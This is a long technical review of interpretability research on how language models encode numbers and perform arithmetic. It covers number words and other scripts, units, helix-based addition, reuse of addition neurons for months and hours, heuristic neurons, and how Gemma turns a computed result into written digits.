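A probe for Mistral 7B had a median error of 19% and an R² of 0.51 on numbers from scientific papers. Yuchi and colleagues suggest that numbers with different roles in a text may lie in different subspaces. That would count against a single encoding, but they did not test the idea.

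A linear probe applied to the seven open models' activity at the end of the question identified the larger number in 94% to 99% of cases, but the models themselves chose it in only 50% to 70%, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4.1 was wrong in about 6% of cases and GPT-4.1-mini in 8%. The models made no mistakes when both numbers had the same notation.

Part of this gap comes from the prompt. It contained one worked example, and Llama 2 always chose the number in the same position as that example's correct answer. More examples improved every model's answers, although the small models stayed near chance when the two numbers were within about 7% of each other. The classifier, by contrast, was trained on 8,000 problems. It could also do part of the comparison itself, because if a vector contains the logarithms of both numbers, a weighted sum can subtract one from the other. In four of the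 seven models, however, the classifier did much better on close pairs than a comparison of the probes' estimates, so those models had probably compared the numbers internally.

Timing may be another reason. Probes for scientific notation worked best near the last layers, which Yuchi and colleagues think is too late for the model to use the value in a comparison. Across the seven models, those whose probes worked better in the first three layers also tended to answer more accurately.

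Fine-tuning on the comparison task raised the average accuracy of the open models' answers from 57% to 92%. The models could already compare numbers written in the same notation, so they should not have needed this training if both notations led to the same encoding and later layers read numbers from it. The failures before fine-tuning therefore suggest that a model can represent the value of a number in scientific notation without having it in the form, or at the layer, that its usual comparison process needs.

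### Number words and other scripts

The digits 17 and the word "seventeen" have no token in common. If a model represents them alike, the shared embedding table can't be the reason, as it could have been in many of the comparisons between tasks.

In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) searched the MLP layers of 17 models, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters, for neurons with a bell-shaped response, which are most active for a certain number and less active for smaller and larger ones. They then correlated each neuron's responses to digits with its responses to the matching number words. In the Llama, Phi and Mistral families, the correlation was between 0.59 and 0.70, compared with 0.30 to 0.51 for random neurons. The correlation was weaker in Qwen models.

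Some neurons therefore respond to a number in either form, but far from perfectly. The difference from random neurons was large in Phi and modest in Ministral, a member of the Mistral family. The kinds of neurons Wu and colleagues found also depended on how they selected them. When they ranked neurons by linear correlation with the number, they found only neurons whose activity rises or falls steadily as the number increases. Neurons with bell-shaped responses appeared only with a different criterion. They also did not test whether changing the neurons' activity changes the models' answers.

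Štefánik and colleagues tested whether the words "one" to "ten" follow a wave pattern like the one for digits. For each word, they fitted a probe to the embeddings of the other nine and used it to identify the missing one. Their new probe identified five to eight of the ten words, depending on the model, while the earlier kind usually identified three or four. Because they trained these probes only on words, the result shows that words and digits have similar patterns, but not that they share the same directions. Hu and colleagues gave their models both digits and words, but only for the numbers 1 to 9.

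Writing numbers in another script can change the symbols while keeping the decimal system the same. In *1,729 vs. १७२९* (2026), Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues rewrote 336 arithmetic problems in 20 scripts, including Devanagari, which is used for Hindi, and gave them to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B. Replacing the standard digits reduced accuracy by about 66% to 87% on average, even though the models converted numbers from these scripts into standard digits with an average accuracy of 77% to 92% in a separate test.

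All four models converted every Devanagari test number correctly, but in a statistical analysis that excluded Gemini, the odds of solving a Devanagari problem were about one seventh of those for standard digits. The analysis controlled for the number of tokens per digit, so longer token sequences don't fully explain the difference.

These results do not show where the models fail. A model can translate १७२९ one symbol at a time without representing the value 1,729. The models also had to write their answers correctly, and Reddy and colleagues note that many output tokens for less common scripts are rare. But telling the models the name of the script made no noticeable difference, while a list matching each symbol to a standard digit helped most. Such a list would be of little use if both scripts already led to the same encoding, so standard digits seem to make it easier for the models to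 use their usual arithmetic.

Punctuation affects models' performance even when the digits are standard. English writes 922,436.38 where several other languages write 922.436,38. When Reddy and colleagues asked for answers in the same format as the question, models did worst with the second style. One reason they suggest is that groups of digits separated by periods often appear in training text as internet addresses, which have nothing to do with arithmetic.

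### When spelling and value disagree

Digits can express a quantity, or they can form a string whose numerical value is irrelevant, such as a telephone number or an internet address. Language models encounter both uses. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) studied whether models keep the two uses apart. They asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of integers from 0 to 999 on a scale from 0 to 1, and averaged each pair's ratings across the two orders of presentation. Psychologists use the same method to infer how people represent things they can't describe directly.

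The researchers then tried to predict the ratings from two kinds of distance. Edit distance counts the single-character changes (insertions, deletions or replacements) needed to turn one string into the other. Their numerical distance depends on the ratio between the numbers. For positive numbers, leaving out a tiny constant that allows for zero, it is

d(x, y) = 1 − exp(−|log x − log y|) = 1 − (smaller number / larger number)

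The numbers 199 and 200 are close in value but very different as strings. Their numerical distance is 1 − 199/200 = 0.005, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. Their edit distance is 3, the largest possible for numbers up to 999, because all three digits differ.

The table shows how much of the variation in the ratings each distance explains (R²), averaged over the six models. In two conditions, the prompt put each number inside int( ) or str( ), which programmers use to mark a value as an integer or a string of characters.

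| Form of the numbers | Numerical distance | Edit distance | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.73 |
| int( ) | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| str( ) | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.62 |

For plain numbers, value matters more than spelling, but adding edit distance still improves the prediction by 0.12. Marking the numbers as integers reduces the influence of spelling without removing it, while unfamiliar notation increases that influence. When the numbers were in base 4, the share explained by numerical distance in Llama 3.1 70B fell from 0.78 to 0.34, and the share explained by edit distance rose from 0.11 to 0.37.

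Marjieh and colleagues also trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B to predict numerical distance and edit distance from the activity at the end of the prompt. The probe's estimates of numerical distance had a correlation of 0.92 with the true values and 0.39 with edit distance. The researchers take this as a sign that the model mixes the two. But the two distances are related, since numbers of different lengths tend to differ in both, so an accurate probe for numerical distance would also show some correlation with edit distance.

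The influence of spelling could come from the numerical encoding itself rather than from a second encoding for strings. Each number up to 999 is a single token in these models, so 685 and 785 have no token in common. But they differ by 100, which puts them at the same point on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, like those in the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark found in GPT-J. An encoding that is useful for arithmetic would therefore make numbers with common digits similar. The experiment did not test this explanation, which also would not account for the effect of int( ) and str( ). That effect shows that context changes how much each kind of similarity matters.

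*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) examined distances between internal vectors instead of ratings. Differences in the logarithm of the value explained 55% to 63% of the variation in these distances, while the number of digits explained 8% to 15%. This supports the view that size matters most, but digit count is only one aspect of spelling and is the same for 685, 785 and 791.

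Marjieh and colleagues tested whether the spelling of numbers can lead models to wrong decisions. In one problem, a model needed a compound at about 785 parts per million and had to choose between test tubes with 685 and 791. The second is much closer in value, but the first differs from 785 in only one digit. Across thousands of such problems, Llama 3.1 8B chose the tube with the more similar spelling in 37% of cases, Llama 3.1 70B in 11% and GPT-4o in 0.02%. With five-digit numbers, the figures were 47%, 19% and 0.4%. GPT-4o almost never chose the wrong tube, even though its similarity ratings depended heavily on edit distance. Spelling may therefore influence similarity ratings without much effect on practical choices, at least in a stronger model.

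### Quantities with units

A length of 110 cm is shorter than one of 1.2 m, even though 110 is the larger number. A model could compare the two lengths by converting both to metres and then treating 1.1 and 1.2 like any other pair of numbers. This would let it reuse the same number encoding and comparison method for every unit. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters do this.

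They describe each comparison by a margin, which is positive if the first quantity is larger. Here r₁ and r₂ are the numbers, s₁ and s₂ are the sizes of the units, and the logarithms are in base 10:

margin = (log r₁ − log r₂) + (log s₁ − log s₂)

For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the log difference between the numbers is log 110 − log 1.2 = 1.96, and the log difference between the units is log 0.01 − log 1 = −2. The sum is negative (−0.04), so 1.2 m is slightly longer. Converting 110 cm to 1.1 m first gives the same result, since log 1.1 − log 1.2 is also −0.04. A model could therefore compare lengths correctly without representing a converted length.

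The models were accurate when the margin was large and much less accurate when it was close to zero. They also tended to do worse when a comparison mixed metric and imperial units. Poor accuracy near zero does not rule out conversion, because a model that converted lengths imprecisely would also confuse similar lengths.

To distinguish the two accounts, Sasaki and colleagues tried to predict how strongly a model preferred one answer over the other by fitting weighted sums of different kinds of information. The table gives the R² for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on metric lengths. In the close comparisons, the longer length is at most about 1.6 times the shorter one.

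| Information used for the prediction | All comparisons | Close comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Which number is larger and which unit is larger | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Exact differences between numbers and between units | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| Both lengths on a common scale | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| Margin | 0.69 | 0.02 |

The best predictor in the table ignores how large the differences are. Such a rule can't always give the right answer. For example, it treats 110 cm and 130 cm the same when comparing each with 1.2 m, because both have a larger number and a smaller unit, even though only 130 cm is longer than 1.2 m.

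The low figures for close comparisons need careful interpretation because the researchers fitted the weights on comparisons of all sizes. A model that converted units perfectly would switch its preference abruptly at a margin of zero, and a weighted sum of exact values would predict that switch badly. But the two simple cues would not predict such a model's answers well either when the units differ, so their success is evidence against exact conversion.

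Sasaki and colleagues then used distributed alignment search at the last token of the second unit. They searched for one subspace encoding the difference between the numbers and another encoding the difference between the units, and replaced the activity in each with activity from a separate donor prompt. The model's answer changed as predicted more often than when they searched for subspaces encoding the two converted lengths. This held in every layer they reported and in several other models.

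However, the swaps for converted lengths also worked better than chance, so the activity contains at least some information about converted lengths. In the successful test, the prediction was the sign of the sum of the two exact differences, which is the correct rule. The swaps therefore support the view that models compare numbers and units separately, but they do not show that models use only the crude cues from the table. Sasaki and colleagues say that their methods describe behaviour at a high level and do not identify a unique mechanism.

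If a model converted every quantity to a single value before comparing, the converted lengths should have been the best targets for both prediction and intervention. They were not, so conversion cannot be the whole explanation. The numbers 110 and 1.2 may still share an encoding, because a model could encode both in the usual way and keep the units separate.

By contrast, a version of Qwen3 that writes out its reasoning often converted the units explicitly before answering, sometimes in both directions, although it could still take shortcuts when one quantity was obviously larger. Once the model has written 1.2 m as 120 cm, it only has to compare 110 and 120, two ordinary numbers in the same notation.

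## Whether the computation is also shared between tasks

Maltoni and Ferrara also guess that large models learn a separate regressor for each task. The regressor is the part that computes the result's value from the operands' values.

This half of the guess could be wrong because several tasks might use the same regressor, or because a model might calculate with something other than a regressor, such as a lookup table. There is evidence of both in language models.

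### Adding by rotation

After finding that GPT-J encodes numbers as a helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark also proposed how it adds them. A number's angle on each circle is proportional to its value, so the angle of a + b is the angle of a plus the angle of b. A model can therefore add by turning each circle further, like the hand of a clock. They call this the Clock algorithm, a name that other researchers had given to a similar method in small transformers. For 17 + 35, it works like this:

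| Period | Angle of 17 | Angle of 35 | Sum, minus full turns | Information about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 180° | 0° | Even |
| 5 | 144° | 0° | 144° | Remainder of 2 when divided by 5 |
| 10 | 252° | 180° | 72° | Last digit 2 |
| 100 | 61.2° | 126° | 187.2° | 52 |

Adding the angles for 17 and 35 gives a last digit of 2 on the circle with period 10, where each step is 36°, and 52 on the circle with period 100, where each step is 3.6°. Unlike the column method, rotation needs no separate carry. The circle with period 10 drops the 1 carried from 7 + 5, but the circle with period 100 already includes it because its angles depend on the full numbers 17 and 35.

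The helix contains the cosine and sine of each angle rather than the angle itself, and adding two cosines does not give the cosine of the sum. The right values come from the angle-sum identities:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

At period 10, 17 has a cosine of −0.309 and a sine of −0.951, and 35 has a cosine of −1 and a sine of 0. The identities give

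cosine: (−0.309)(−1) − (−0.951)(0) = 0.309

sine: (−0.951)(−1) + (−0.309)(0) = 0.951

which are the cosine and sine of 72°. Every term multiplies a value from one operand by a value from the other, which a plain weighted sum cannot do. The MLP layers can. GPT-J's neurons pass a single weighted sum through a curved function, and this can approximate a product because (x + y)² − (x − y)² = 4xy.

Kantamneni and Tegmark traced addition through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of both operands to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for a + b, and those in layers 19 to 27 convert it into scores for the answer tokens. In some layers, patching in a fitted nine-term helix for a + b restored the right answer better than patching in the 27 directions along which the real vectors vary most.

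Individual neurons also fit this account. When the researchers kept about 1% of the neurons and replaced the activity of the rest with its average, GPT-J still solved 80% of the problems. They approximated the input to each remaining neuron as a sum of waves in a, b and a + b. With these fitted inputs, the model did about three quarters as well as with the real ones. Up to layer 18, the neurons depended mainly on the waves for a and b, and from layer 19 mainly on those for a + b.

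Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find where GPT-J carries out the angle-sum identities. They have good evidence for the addition's inputs and outputs, but less for the operation in between. Small transformers can learn a different method for modular addition, known as the Pizza algorithm, and Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the Clock may be only one of several methods in a large model. The helix for a + b had a weaker effect in Llama 3.1 8B than in GPT-J, perhaps because Llama's MLPs have a different design.

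If the account is right, "regressor" is a reasonable word for this mechanism, because it takes vectors for two values and returns a vector for a third in the same format, as in Maltoni and Ferrara's formula. It could also subtract by reversing the sign of b's sine, which turns each circle backward instead of forward.

### Months, weekdays and hours as ordinary sums

Questions about dates and times can show whether a model uses this kind of addition outside explicit sums. Feucht and colleagues found that, to find the month six months after August, Llama-3.1-8B treats August as 8, computes 6 + 8 = 14, and then maps 14 to February. Language models also represent the months on a circle with twelve positions, so the model could have found the answer more directly by going halfway around that circle.

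One study tested a model on months, weekdays, 24-hour times and plain addition of numbers up to 100. The model answered every month question correctly when the sum was at most 12, as in "four months after January", but only 55% of them when the sum was larger. This was a first clue that the model may not add months on a circle, where December to January is a step like any other and larger sums should be no harder.

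The researchers then used distributed alignment search, the method described earlier for finding causal subspaces, to locate the starting month (or day, hour or number), the offset and the result. In all four tasks, the important change happened at the last position, in the MLP of layer 18. The table shows how often swaps in the best subspace changed the answer as predicted.

| Task | Starting point, before the MLP | Offset, before the MLP | Result, after the MLP |
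|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

Swapping the starting month worked about 80 percentage points less often after this MLP than before it, which suggests that the model had already combined the month with the offset. In plain addition, the operands were hard to separate even before the MLP, so the match between addition and the other tasks is clearer for results than for operands.

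Four tasks could change at the same layer without sharing anything else, so Feucht and colleagues tested whether they share an encoding of the result by copying activity from one task into another. They copied only the activity within the combined subspaces of the two tasks, without fitting a rotation. When they copied the result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. Copying at layer 18 produced the predicted answer at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. For months, it did so about as often as the model normally answers such questions correctly.

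Patching activity in the other direction, from "six months after August" into an addition problem, made the model write 14. Sums of 9 and 21 both correspond to September, but their patches produced different numbers. If layer 18 had computed the answer on a circle of twelve months, the two sums would have looked the same, and their patches could not have produced different numbers. Probes found a circular arrangement of the resulting months, weekdays or hours at the last position only in layers 22 to 25, well after the addition.

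In over 60% of these patches, the model wrote either the predicted number or a number exactly 100 higher. The researchers suggest that the extra 100 appears because the model never needs a hundreds digit for months. Encoding numbers on circles would also explain the error, because 14 and 114 are at the same point on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100.

These are the periods the researchers found when they trained probes on the sums in plain addition. They then used the probes, without retraining them, to steer the other tasks. For each period T, a pair of probes reads a cosine c and a sine s from the vector at layer 18. These give a point at distance r = √(c² + s²) from the centre of the circle. To make the model act as if the sum were n′, the intervention moves the point to

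c′ = 10r cos(360° × n′/T)

s′ = 10r sin(360° × n′/T)

The sum in "What is four months after March?" is 3 + 4 = 7. Steering the sum to 6 moves the angle on the period-10 circle from 252° to 216°, and corresponding changes on the other circles should change the answer from July to June. On average, steering raised the probability of the intended answer in all four tasks, so directions found using addition problems also control answers about months, weekdays and hours.

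The factor of 10 in the formula is a serious weakness. It makes each circle ten times larger, so the intervention shows that a very strong signal along these directions can change the answer, but not that the normal signal determines it. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary by the interpretability company behind the work, calls the account "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason. The patches don't have this problem, because they use activity at its natural size. The steering results also varied a lot around the average. Steering worked for most targets in "seven months after January" but largely failed in "three months after January".

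Weekdays fit less neatly than months. Patches from weekdays into addition gave numbers that were too high by four, as if Monday were 5 rather than 1, while steering worked best with Saturday as 0. The researchers chose both numberings after seeing the results and call this part of the evidence messy. The two numberings may be compatible, because steering for weekdays used only the circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10, where numbers that differ by 10 are at the same point. If Monday is 5, then Saturday to the following Friday are 10 to 16, which are at the same points as 0 to 6. Some ambiguity remains, since Tuesday (6) and Friday (16) also share a point.

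### The neurons behind the shared sum

The patches show that a question about months produces an ordinary sum inside the model, but separate components could compute the sums for different tasks and write them in the same format. Feucht and colleagues therefore looked for the neurons that compute the sum, selecting those in layer 18's MLP whose output vectors lie largely within the subspace for the result. They found 28 such neurons for addition, about 0.2% of the layer, along with 26 for hours, 16 for months and 15 for weekdays. All but one of the neurons for the other three tasks were also among the 28 for addition.

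The researchers then switched off either these 28 neurons or all the other neurons in the same MLP. The table covers offsets of up to one full cycle for months, weekdays and hours.

| Task | Normal accuracy | Only the 28 neurons on | The 28 neurons off | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% | 8% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% | 14% |
| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% | 4% |
| Addition | 95% | 86% | 24% | 0.5% |

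The 28 neurons account for most of this MLP's contribution in all four tasks. The model also has other ways to find the answer, since accuracy stayed well above guessing without these neurons. With only these neurons on, most addition errors occurred when both operands were large, so the selection probably missed some neurons for the longer periods.

Each neuron's response to the sum repeats with one of the six periods, and the neuron writes to the circle with the same period, so the neurons form separate groups that work in parallel. For 6 + 8, the group for period 2 only has to compute that the sum is even. The group for period 5 only has to compute that the sum leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5, and the group for period 10 that it ends in 4.

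Llama's MLP design helps with the multiplication that rotation requires, because each neuron multiplies two weighted sums. In 17 of the 28 neurons, one sum depends mainly on the starting point and the other mainly on the offset. In one neuron from the group for period 5, the first sum is large when the hour is a multiple of 5, and the second is large when the offset leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. Its output is therefore large for "six hours after 15:00", where the total, 21, also leaves a remainder of 1. Each neuron in the group pushes the result in a fixed direction on the circle, by an amount that depends on the hour and the offset, and the combined push points roughly to the correct remainder.

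In plain addition, each of the 28 neurons computes two weighted sums, and both sums depend on both operands. The neurons' activity patterns are still similar across the tasks, but the two ways of reading the operands do not match perfectly.

"Regressor" describes these neurons fairly well, although the regressor consists of several small parts, one for each period. Whether they contradict the guess that each task has a separate regressor depends on what counts as a task. If months, weekdays, hours and sums are four tasks, they clearly do. If they are all one task, addition, the result shows only that a model can identify an addition problem in different words. The guess is compatible with either definition of a task. But a model that had learned a regressor for each kind of question would not need to turn August into 8, so at least the strictest version of the guess is wrong.

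The experiment covers a single model. All of its tasks involve addition, so it can't show whether the 28 neurons are specific to addition or would matter just as much for multiplication. It also leaves out questions that count backwards, such as "four months before July", and questions about the time between two dates. Those questions would show whether the same neurons are also used for subtraction.

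### A lookup table for last digits

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku also seems to reuse part of its addition mechanism outside explicit sums. ht0324's review of Anthropic's 2025 paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes one of the model's features, a pattern of activity that responds to a recognizable kind of input. This feature is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, as in 36 + 59, and it promotes answers that end in 5. It is also active when the model works out the year in a citation or fills in a value in a spreadsheet.

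These contexts are more varied than the questions about months and hours, because a citation doesn't explicitly pose an addition problem. If a model had learned a separate regressor for each kind of text, we would not expect it to use the same feature in all of them.

The feature works like one entry in a table of last digits, not like a regressor, and it can't tell 95 from 45. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) reports that Haiku combines such lookup tables with an estimate of the answer's size. For 36 + 59, estimating that the answer is between 91 and 99 would be enough, since 95 is the only number in that range that ends in 5. A regressor could produce this estimate, so the term may fit that half of the mechanism.

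The difference from Llama may be smaller than it looks. A group of neurons that computes a sum's position on the circle with period 10 gives the same information as a table of last digits. Researchers will see table entries if they examine one feature at a time, and a rotation if they fit sines and cosines to many neurons.

Haiku also reused a calculation across different written forms of a number. In an example from the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's site for interpretability research, the model had to find √0.64 while writing out its reasoning, and internally it did so by computing √64. This is a single example, but a model with a separate method for decimals would not need √64 to find √0.64.

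### Many partial rules

Nikankin et al. argue that language models do not use a single procedure even for one operation. They examined addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3, with operands up to 300. In Llama 3 8B, only about 200 neurons in each later MLP layer were needed for most of the model's performance on an operation.

Many of these neurons follow simple rules, which the researchers call heuristics. One neuron responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, such as 226 − 68, and slightly raises the scores of all numbers in that range. Others respond when an operand is even, when a result has a certain digit in a certain place, or when both operands are equal. No neuron identifies 158 on its own, but 158 may be the only number whose score all the active neurons raise.

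To check that the model uses these rules, the researchers switched off all the neurons that follow a given rule. Accuracy, which had been about 95%, fell by an average of 29 percentage points on problems to which the rule applied and by less on other problems. The researchers also chose neurons separately for each problem. Switching off neurons whose rules applied to the problem lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number whose rules did not.

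The researchers matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one rule, but the bar for a match was fairly low. A neuron counted if the rule predicted 60% of the problems that activated it most, and they tried many rules based on ranges, remainders and digit patterns. A neuron that responds in waves could match several of these rules.

The heuristics and the Clock may therefore partly describe the same neurons. Feucht et al. found one neuron that responds when an even and an odd number give an odd sum, and another that responds only when two even numbers give an even sum. Each could count as a heuristic, but together they form the group for period 2. The accounts differ on whether the rules fit together into a method that works for any pair of numbers, as they seem to in layer 18 of Llama. Nikankin et al. studied all the layers from 16 onwards, including layers that, in GPT-J at least,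 mostly convert a finished sum into an answer. A neuron there that is active for results between 150 and 180 may be responding to a result that earlier layers have already computed.

"Regressor" is a poor name for any one of these neurons. Together they could be called a regressor, because a large set of rules for limited ranges is one way to approximate a function. But by that standard almost any mechanism that gets the right answer would be a regressor, so the label couldn't be used to predict how the model calculates.

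The same study also compared the operations. For each one, the researchers took the 3,200 most important neurons in Llama 3 8B and measured how far the sets overlapped. The neurons common to two operations made up, on average, 54% of all the neurons in either set. They describe this as relatively low and treat each operation as a separate circuit. But if two sets of 3,200 share x neurons, then

x / (6,400 − x) = 0.54

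which gives x ≈ 2,240. Two operations therefore have about 70% of their important neurons in common. Since each set contains only about 1.5% of the neurons in a layer, two random selections would have almost none in common.

The overlap is large, but it does not show that the operations share a regressor. The researchers matched neurons to rules separately for each operation, and the same neuron can match one rule in addition and another in subtraction. Some of the rules also depend on a single operand, such as whether it is even. A neuron that matches one of these rules could be useful in every operation as part of a shared encoding, without computing any of the results.

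### Multiplication

The case for separate regressors is strongest for multiplication, because adding angles gives the wrong answer. The last digit of 17 × 35 is 5, which is at 180° on the period-10 circle. Adding the angles of 17 and 35 gives 72°, the position of 2. A component that adds angles can only give the position of the sum, so a model that uses circles to multiply must combine the two numbers' positions differently.

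A model could still reuse addition to multiply if it represented numbers as logarithms, since log 17 + log 35 = log 595. This would work well for estimating the size of a product, but a 1% error would shift the answer here by about 6, so the model would need another way to find the last digit.

The arithmetic operations also differ in which attention heads they need. Nikankin et al. looked for the smallest set of heads that would preserve most of Llama 3 8B's performance on each operation. Addition, subtraction and division each needed six heads, while multiplication needed 20. All four operations share three heads, which copy the first operand, the operator and the second operand to the last position. The heads for multiplication also include all six for subtraction and four of the six for addition. The model therefore seems to move the operands in the same way for all four operations but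 to need additional information for multiplication.

This fits the guess that the tasks share the input but not the computation. It also fits Juan and colleagues' finding that Gemma's causal subspaces for products form a separate group from those for sums and differences. Neither result shows what the regressor for multiplication is, or whether there is only one.

### Addition and subtraction in one small network

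Addition and subtraction are more closely related, and researchers can examine in detail how the two share components in small networks. Quirke and colleagues trained 46 transformers with two to four layers on numbers of 5 to 15 digits, using one token per digit. Some learned addition, some subtraction and some both. Twenty-nine of the 46 made fewer than ten mistakes in a million problems.

Problems are hardest when a carry passes through several digits. In 555 + 448 = 1003, the network has to write the leading 1 first, although it depends on the last digits. The researchers describe a method that sorts each pair of digits into one of three groups. A sum of 10 or more produces a carry, a sum of 8 or less does not, and a sum of 9 produces one only if it receives a carry from the right. In this example, the hundreds and tens both sum to 9 (5 + 4), and the units (5 + 8) produce a carry. That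 carry passes through the tens and then the hundreds, so the answer begins with 1.

Subtraction can use the same procedure with a different first step:

| Step | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Find each digit, before any carry or borrow | Add the digits and keep the last digit | Subtract the digits and drop any borrow |
| Certain carry or borrow | The digits add up to 10 or more | The first digit is smaller |
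| Uncertain | The digits add up to 9 | The digits are equal |
| Settle uncertain cases | Use the digits to the right | Use the digits to the right |

In the networks that learned both operations, individual components contributed to both, whether the network was trained from scratch or started with weights from one that could already add. Most networks that started with copied weights quickly became accurate at both operations. But repeatedly resetting those weights to their original values during training lowered accuracy. The addition components were therefore a good starting point, but they had to change before they could serve both operations.

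Two operations can thus share components in a small network without using the same regressor. The method these networks use is not regression, because they sort pairs of digits and pass carries along, and never need to represent the value of 555 as a single quantity. This is a version of the column method, which Maltoni and Ferrara rejected for their own small networks. The training probably encouraged it, because the researchers added many extra problems with long carries and split every number into digits. Llama 3 reads 555 as one token, so it has less need to learn such a method.

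### Comparing two values

Comparison is simpler than addition because the model only has to determine which value is larger. In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024) asked models to compare birth years, death years and latitudes, with questions such as whether one footballer was born before another. The prompt does not include the numbers, so the model has to recall them. The researchers kept only people and places whose values the model could recall.

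They recorded the model's activity at each name in the comparison questions and predicted the year or latitude from it using partial least squares, a method that looks for directions related to a target value. Five directions were enough for an R² above 0.8. They then pushed the activity at the second name along the first of these directions, much as Zhu and colleagues did with the answers to additions. In Llama 3 8B, this changed the answers about birth and death years much more often than a push in a random direction did. It also worked for birth years in Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, but only in roughly the first half of the layers. For latitude, the effect was only slightly larger than with a random push. This is not surprising, since Llama answered just 56% of the latitude comparisons correctly even with the best prompt, compared with 50% for guessing.

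The score counts any change of answer, even one opposite to what the push should cause. A stronger test would have checked whether making the second person appear to have been born later makes the model more likely to answer "yes" when asked whether the first was born earlier. Even so, pushes along the chosen direction changed more answers than pushes along random ones, which suggests that the models use something related to the year when they compare two people.

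A single direction can be enough to compare two years. An error of one year makes a sum wrong, but it affects a comparison only if the two years are very close. Comparison may therefore rely on the line in a number's encoding, while addition depends mostly on the circles. If so, two tasks could share an encoding and still use different parts of it. When models compare quantities with units, they seem to treat the number and the unit separately.

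The mechanism that compares two numbers is more like a classifier than a regressor, because it outputs "yes" or "no" rather than a value, but it could still be part of a regressor for subtraction. In the small networks that Quirke and colleagues studied, the borrows determine the sign of a − b, and therefore which number is larger. A language model could compare two birth years by starting to subtract them and using only the sign. The experiment by El-Shangiti and colleagues can't show whether comparison has its own mechanism, because shifting the representation of one year along the direction that encodes it would change the answer either way.

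## How a computed result becomes written digits

Maltoni and Ferrara guess that tasks also share the last step, in which a model turns the value of a result into tokens. This step poses a problem for models that write one digit at a time, such as Gemma. To answer 17 + 35, Gemma has to write the 5 without interference from the 2, and then write the 2. It could work out the 2 only after writing the 5, or it could compute 52 before writing anything and keep the 2 for the next step.

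### Readout directions and hidden directions

Juan and colleagues studied how Gemma4-12B-it turns a computed result into written digits by examining the causal subspaces they had found in the model. Each subspace has 22 dimensions and controls the result at layer 43 of 48, just before the model starts to write. The researchers divided each subspace according to what the output layer can detect.

The output layer scores each digit using a stored vector. Only the differences between the ten scores matter, because adding the same amount to all of them leaves the choice unchanged. After the researchers subtracted the ten vectors' average from each one, the vectors spanned only nine dimensions. The researchers then identified nine readout directions in the causal subspace, which contain all of its overlap with the digit vectors. The other 13 directions, called the hidden directions, have no such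 overlap, so a change along them can't affect the choice of digit unless a later layer converts it.

Only about a tenth of the causal subspace lies along the digit vectors, but that part is essential. Removing it reduced the share of swaps that produced the complete intended answer from between 70% and 87%, depending on the condition, to less than 1%. Removing nine random directions instead left that share between 34% and 79%.

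The researchers also edited the two parts separately, using pairs of problems whose answers start with different digits. Copying only the donor's readout part gave the donor's first digit a probability of 94.7%. Copying only the hidden part gave that digit a probability of 14.0% and produced the donor's complete answer in 3% to 6% of cases. On this evidence alone, the hidden part seems to have little effect on what the model writes.

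### One swap, step by step

The picture changes when the two parts come from different numbers. Suppose the base problem is 17 + 14 = 31, and two donor problems have the answers 52 and 57. The researchers take the readout part from 52 and the hidden part from 57:

h′ = h₃₁ + P_read(h₅₂ − h₃₁) + P_hidden(h₅₇ − h₃₁)

P_read keeps only the part of a vector along the readout directions, and P_hidden keeps only the part along the hidden directions. Both donor answers start with 5, so the model's first digit should be 5 whichever part determines it. The second digit should be 2 if the readout part determines it and 7 if the hidden part does. If the model instead recomputed the second digit from the prompt, it would probably write 1, because 17 + 14 = 31.

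The model usually wrote the number that the hidden part came from. Over many pairs of this kind, it wrote the equivalent of 57 in 69.2% of cases and the equivalent of 52 in only 3.7%. When both parts came from 52, it wrote 52 in 79.9% of cases. The swap hardly affected the first digit, whose average probability was 0.963 without the swap and 0.965 with it. When the hidden part came from an unrelated number, the model wrote 57 in only 8.9% of cases.

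In a separate set of pairs, the researchers supplied the shared first digit and examined only the next one. The swap made the 7 the most likely next digit in 77.6% of cases. With the readout part alone, the 2 and the 7 were both unlikely (average probabilities of 0.13 and 0.09).

The edit affects the second digit because attention carries its effect to the position where the model processes the 5. Juan and colleagues compared the edit's effect there with the natural difference between a run that answers 57 and one that answers 52. Along the readout directions, the cosine between the two (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated) was 0.11 at layer 44, 0.72 at layer 45 and typically 0.85 in the last layer. Gemma therefore has information about both digits before it writes the first, but it only converts the second into a form the output layer can use when that digit is due.

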